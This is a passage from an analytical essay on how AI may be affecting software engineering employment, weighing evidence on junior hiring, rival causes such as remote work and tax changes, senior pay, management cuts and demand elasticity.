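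Two other studies give reason to doubt that AI caused the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, the decline should be larger at firms that use AI more. Baird and colleagues, cited in Meng and Chen's *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

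Differences in the kind of AI may explain part of the disagreement. In Ide and Talamàs's model, assistants like the original Copilot help beginners most, while AI that works alone competes with them. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but was flat or rising where people mostly work alongside it. If this is right, the spread of coding agents since 2025 should reduce entry-level hiring more than autocomplete did.

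Studies of total employment mostly find little or no effect. Researchers at Yale found almost no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and changes in its employment, and in the 718 firms Chen and Stratton studied, any reduction in total employment from agents was at most 2.9%. These results are consistent with the payroll study, because young workers were 7.4% of its sample. If they were spread across occupations in the same way as other workers, the missing jobs would be about 1% of the total, which a study of all workers could easily fail to detect.

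### Other reasons for the decline

Several other things also went wrong for software engineers in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Interest rates began to rise in March, which made it more expensive to fund unprofitable companies. Customers were returning to shops and offices after the pandemic, and technology firms had hired for a boom that was ending. Developer postings on Indeed peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023.

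In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto tried to separate a slump in the industry from a shock to the occupation. If a software company is short of money and cuts a tenth of every department, coders remain the same share of its staff, but if AI does some of the coders' work, their share falls. Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same share, and found that the actual number had grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since November 2022. The share of coders fell even in industries that employ few of them, so a slump among software companies can't be the whole explanation.

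The timing is less clear. The gap between the actual and calculated numbers widened noticeably only in mid-2024, when coding tools had become much better. But a statistical test for sudden changes found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test did not separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of AI.

A change in American tax law that took effect in 2022 also required companies to deduct the cost of developing software over five years instead of all at once. Suppose a start-up earns $1 million and spends it all on developers. It would have had no taxable profit under the old rule, but under the new one it could deduct at most a fifth of the cost in the first year, so it would owe tax on at least $800,000 it had already spent. That is a good reason to hire fewer engineers, and it would affect coders more than other staff. Crane and Soto think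 the rule should matter less outside software companies, where coders also lost ground, but they call for more research.

Remote work is the most serious rival explanation for the fall in *junior* jobs. New engineers learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, and they are harder to supervise from a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, cite research in which engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback, and the youngest gained most. They used records of 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025 to test whether exposure to AI or to remote work better predicted the fall in the junior share of hiring. Each predicted a fall of about five percentage points on its own. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically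 indistinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for remote work and still found a gap. Their result concerns the number of young people employed, while Lambert and Schindler's concerns the junior share of new hires. Neither can settle the matter for software, because developers rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work. Comparing occupations is most informative when some jobs rank high on one and low on the other. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, don't rule out large effects of AI.

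Remote work makes offshoring easier too. If a firm in Chicago hires its next three junior engineers in Kraków, American payrolls have three fewer junior jobs, as they would if an agent had done the work. The payroll data cover only workers in the United States, so they can't distinguish offshoring from automation. Offshoring would also affect entry-level work most, because well-specified tasks are the easiest to send abroad or give to an agent.

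The age pattern may not be new. Meng and Chen used public data to compare young and older workers in exposed and less exposed industries, and found that young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to the other groups by the end of 2025. The same measure fell by about 15% around the 2001 recession and about 18% around the 2008–09 recession. Employers often protect existing staff in downturns by not hiring new people. But older workers in these industries also lost jobs in both earlier periods, and this time they apparently did not. The recent fall is also larger than those in most periods without a recession.

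Finally, universities produced far more computing graduates than before. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) puts unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1% and attributes it partly to the number who enrolled during the boom. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, gives a rate of 5.6% for recent graduates in general in early 2026. The extra graduates can explain high unemployment, but not the fall in the number of young developers with jobs.

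No single alternative explanation fits all the evidence. The end of a boom doesn't easily explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after interest rates peaked. AI probably accounts for a growing part of the decline, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

Companies may also be reacting to what they expect AI to do. Crane and Soto point out that because hiring and dismissing people is expensive, a firm that expects AI to do junior work in two years might stop hiring juniors today. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey about a year ago expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. But in this year's survey, 14% said it had. A fall in junior hiring is therefore weak evidence that AI can already do a junior engineer's job.

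### Senior engineers and tech leads

Employers want experienced engineers more than they did a few years ago. Tech Times UK reported in October 2026 that US software listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, and Lichtenberg reports that senior developers' pay has jumped. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts this while AI is only about as capable as junior staff, because firms then need more people to handle what the AI can't.

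The payroll data suggest that the reason is the kind of knowledge a job depends on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and written procedures from knowledge that comes with practice. An engineer who has watched a refund system fail, for example, has learned things that aren't in the manual. Employment has fallen among young workers in jobs that depend on textbook knowledge, and risen among experienced workers in jobs that depend on practical knowledge.

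Overall pay figures have changed less. The median American software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, 2.2% more than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022. Averages can mislead, though, because they rise when firms stop hiring low-paid beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. The payroll study also found little change in pay, but it covers only base pay, and senior engineers at technology companies receive much of their pay in shares and bonuses.

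None of this is a sign of the second stage, in which AI replaces tech leads. The first stage may even be causing some of the demand for senior people. Today's senior engineers were juniors five or ten years ago, and a company that stops training beginners has to compete for people trained elsewhere. The Korean study, based on interviews with 14 engineers, describes senior engineers and AI taking over the work juniors used to learn from. If that continues, experienced engineers will become scarcer, and their pay could rise even as AI gets better at their work.

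### Fewer managers, with more people each

Companies have removed many managers. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which around 41% of employees said their company had trimmed management layers the previous year. The survey covers all industries and relies on what employees noticed. At small businesses that use the payroll company Gusto, the average manager managed a little over three people in 2019 and more by 2025, according to Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025).

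Technology firms have gone furthest in increasing the number of people per manager. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Meta had set up an applied AI engineering team with 50 people for each manager, although 25 is usually considered the limit. A thousand engineers need 100 direct managers at ten people each, 40 at 25, and 20 at 50.

The management cuts began too early for AI to have been their original cause. O'Reilly dates them to the layoffs that started in late 2022, when companies such as Meta, Google and Amazon cut management layers that had grown during the hiring sprees of 2021 and 2022. AI at that time could not have managed a team or even its schedule. The explanation that AI can draft performance reviews and coordinate work came later.

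Saving money is the more likely reason even for recent cuts. When Microsoft laid off thousands of people in 2025, it said one of its goals was to have fewer layers of management. Axios judged that companies were mainly trying to save money, particularly because they were spending so much on AI. If so, some managers lost their jobs because of spending on AI, not because AI was doing their work.

AI may still be making such large teams workable. If engineers ask an agent the questions they used to ask their manager, each manager can supervise more people, as in Garicano's formula. But AI doesn't seem to have taken much work off managers. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, which Fortune (2026) cited in April, 75% of heads of human resources said managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. Companies appear to have cut managers first and hoped that software would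 take over their work.

### People who decide what to build

The prediction implies more jobs for people who specify software, but this part of it has the least data. Official American statistics have no separate occupation for software product managers. Ng has observed some teams moving from eight engineers per product manager towards one, but that ratio can fall without any new product manager jobs. A company with 80 engineers and ten product managers could reach four to one by hiring ten more product managers or by dismissing 40 engineers. Teams whose engineers make the product decisions themselves, like Ng's fastest, might need no additional product managers.

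Official job categories offer one indirect test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "computer programmers", who write, modify and test code, separately from "software developers", who also work out what users need and design the system. Programmers earn less, with a median of $100,390. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* cites a 27.5% fall in programmer employment between 2023 and 2025. The number of software developers rose slightly from 2024 to 2025. This matches the prediction well, because the occupation closest to pure coding shrank first. But there were only about a fifth as many programmers as developers in 2022, and some of the change could come from employers giving the same people new titles.

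### What cheaper software does to demand

If engineers need less time for each feature, companies might employ fewer engineers or build many more features. The outcome depends on the *elasticity of demand*, which measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the amount they buy. Demand is called elastic above 1 and inelastic below it.

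Suppose the industry employs 1,000 engineers, their pay stays the same, and the price of software falls in proportion to the labour needed to make it. If each engineer finishes *g* times as much work, the industry needs 1,000 × *g*^(*e* − 1) engineers, where *e* is the elasticity of demand for software.

| Elasticity | Engineers needed if each finishes 1.3 times as much | Engineers needed if each finishes twice as much |
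|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (inelastic) | 877 | 707 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 (elastic) | 1,140 | 1,414 |

The 1.3 comes from Demirer and colleagues, who estimated that releases rose by 30%. The table measures finished software, so a company whose engineers write code ten times faster but release only 30% more belongs in the middle column. Faster coding is slow to increase releases, which limits job losses as well as job gains.

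Crane and Soto think elastic demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to think of new products, so employment could dip before it grows. They also looked at bank tellers, whose number stayed flat from about 1980 as cash machines took over much of their work. Branches became cheaper, so banks opened more of them, and each still needed some tellers. But the number of tellers would have grown dramatically if they had kept their share of banking jobs, so an occupation's total can stay steady even as it loses a large share of its industry's employment.

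Coders may be in a similar position. Crane and Soto find that their employment grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since. If their employment had kept growing in line with their industries, there would be roughly 500,000 more coding jobs. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI destroyed that many jobs, partly because many of the people who would have held them will have found other work.

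Official counts of software developers in the United States are still rising, from 1,693,800 in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, to 1,717,800 in 2025, an increase of 1.4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 1,892,600 by 2035, fewer than the 1,961,400 it projected a year ago for 2034. Its counts are slow to reflect change because its main survey of occupations pools three years of responses. The May 2025 figures include answers from as far back as November 2022, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

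Growth in the total number of software jobs would not necessarily bring entry-level jobs back. For example, a team of three junior and seven senior engineers could become a team of one junior and ten seniors.

### A ladder without its lowest rung

The jobs data so far fit the first stage of the prediction, although remote work, offshoring and the end of a boom could have produced much of the same pattern. The data also fit Gans's alternative, in which the junior role disappears and the jobs above it stay intact. The two differ only in what happens next, because the prediction, unlike Gans's model, requires the decline to reach senior engineers.

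The modest declines in employment among developers in their late twenties could be the first sign that automation is reaching more experienced engineers. They could also be happening because the small groups of graduates hired since 2023 are now reaching that age. Falling pay or fewer job postings for engineers with ten years' experience would be much better evidence, but both pay and postings have been rising.

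Management jobs have not followed the predicted order. They came under pressure at about the same time as entry-level hiring, while the engineers between those two levels gained. The early cuts to management had little to do with what AI could do, so they don't show that AI was automating several levels at once. If companies now use agents to keep teams of 50 running, it will become hard to tell whether AI replaced a manager or the company simply decided it could do without one.
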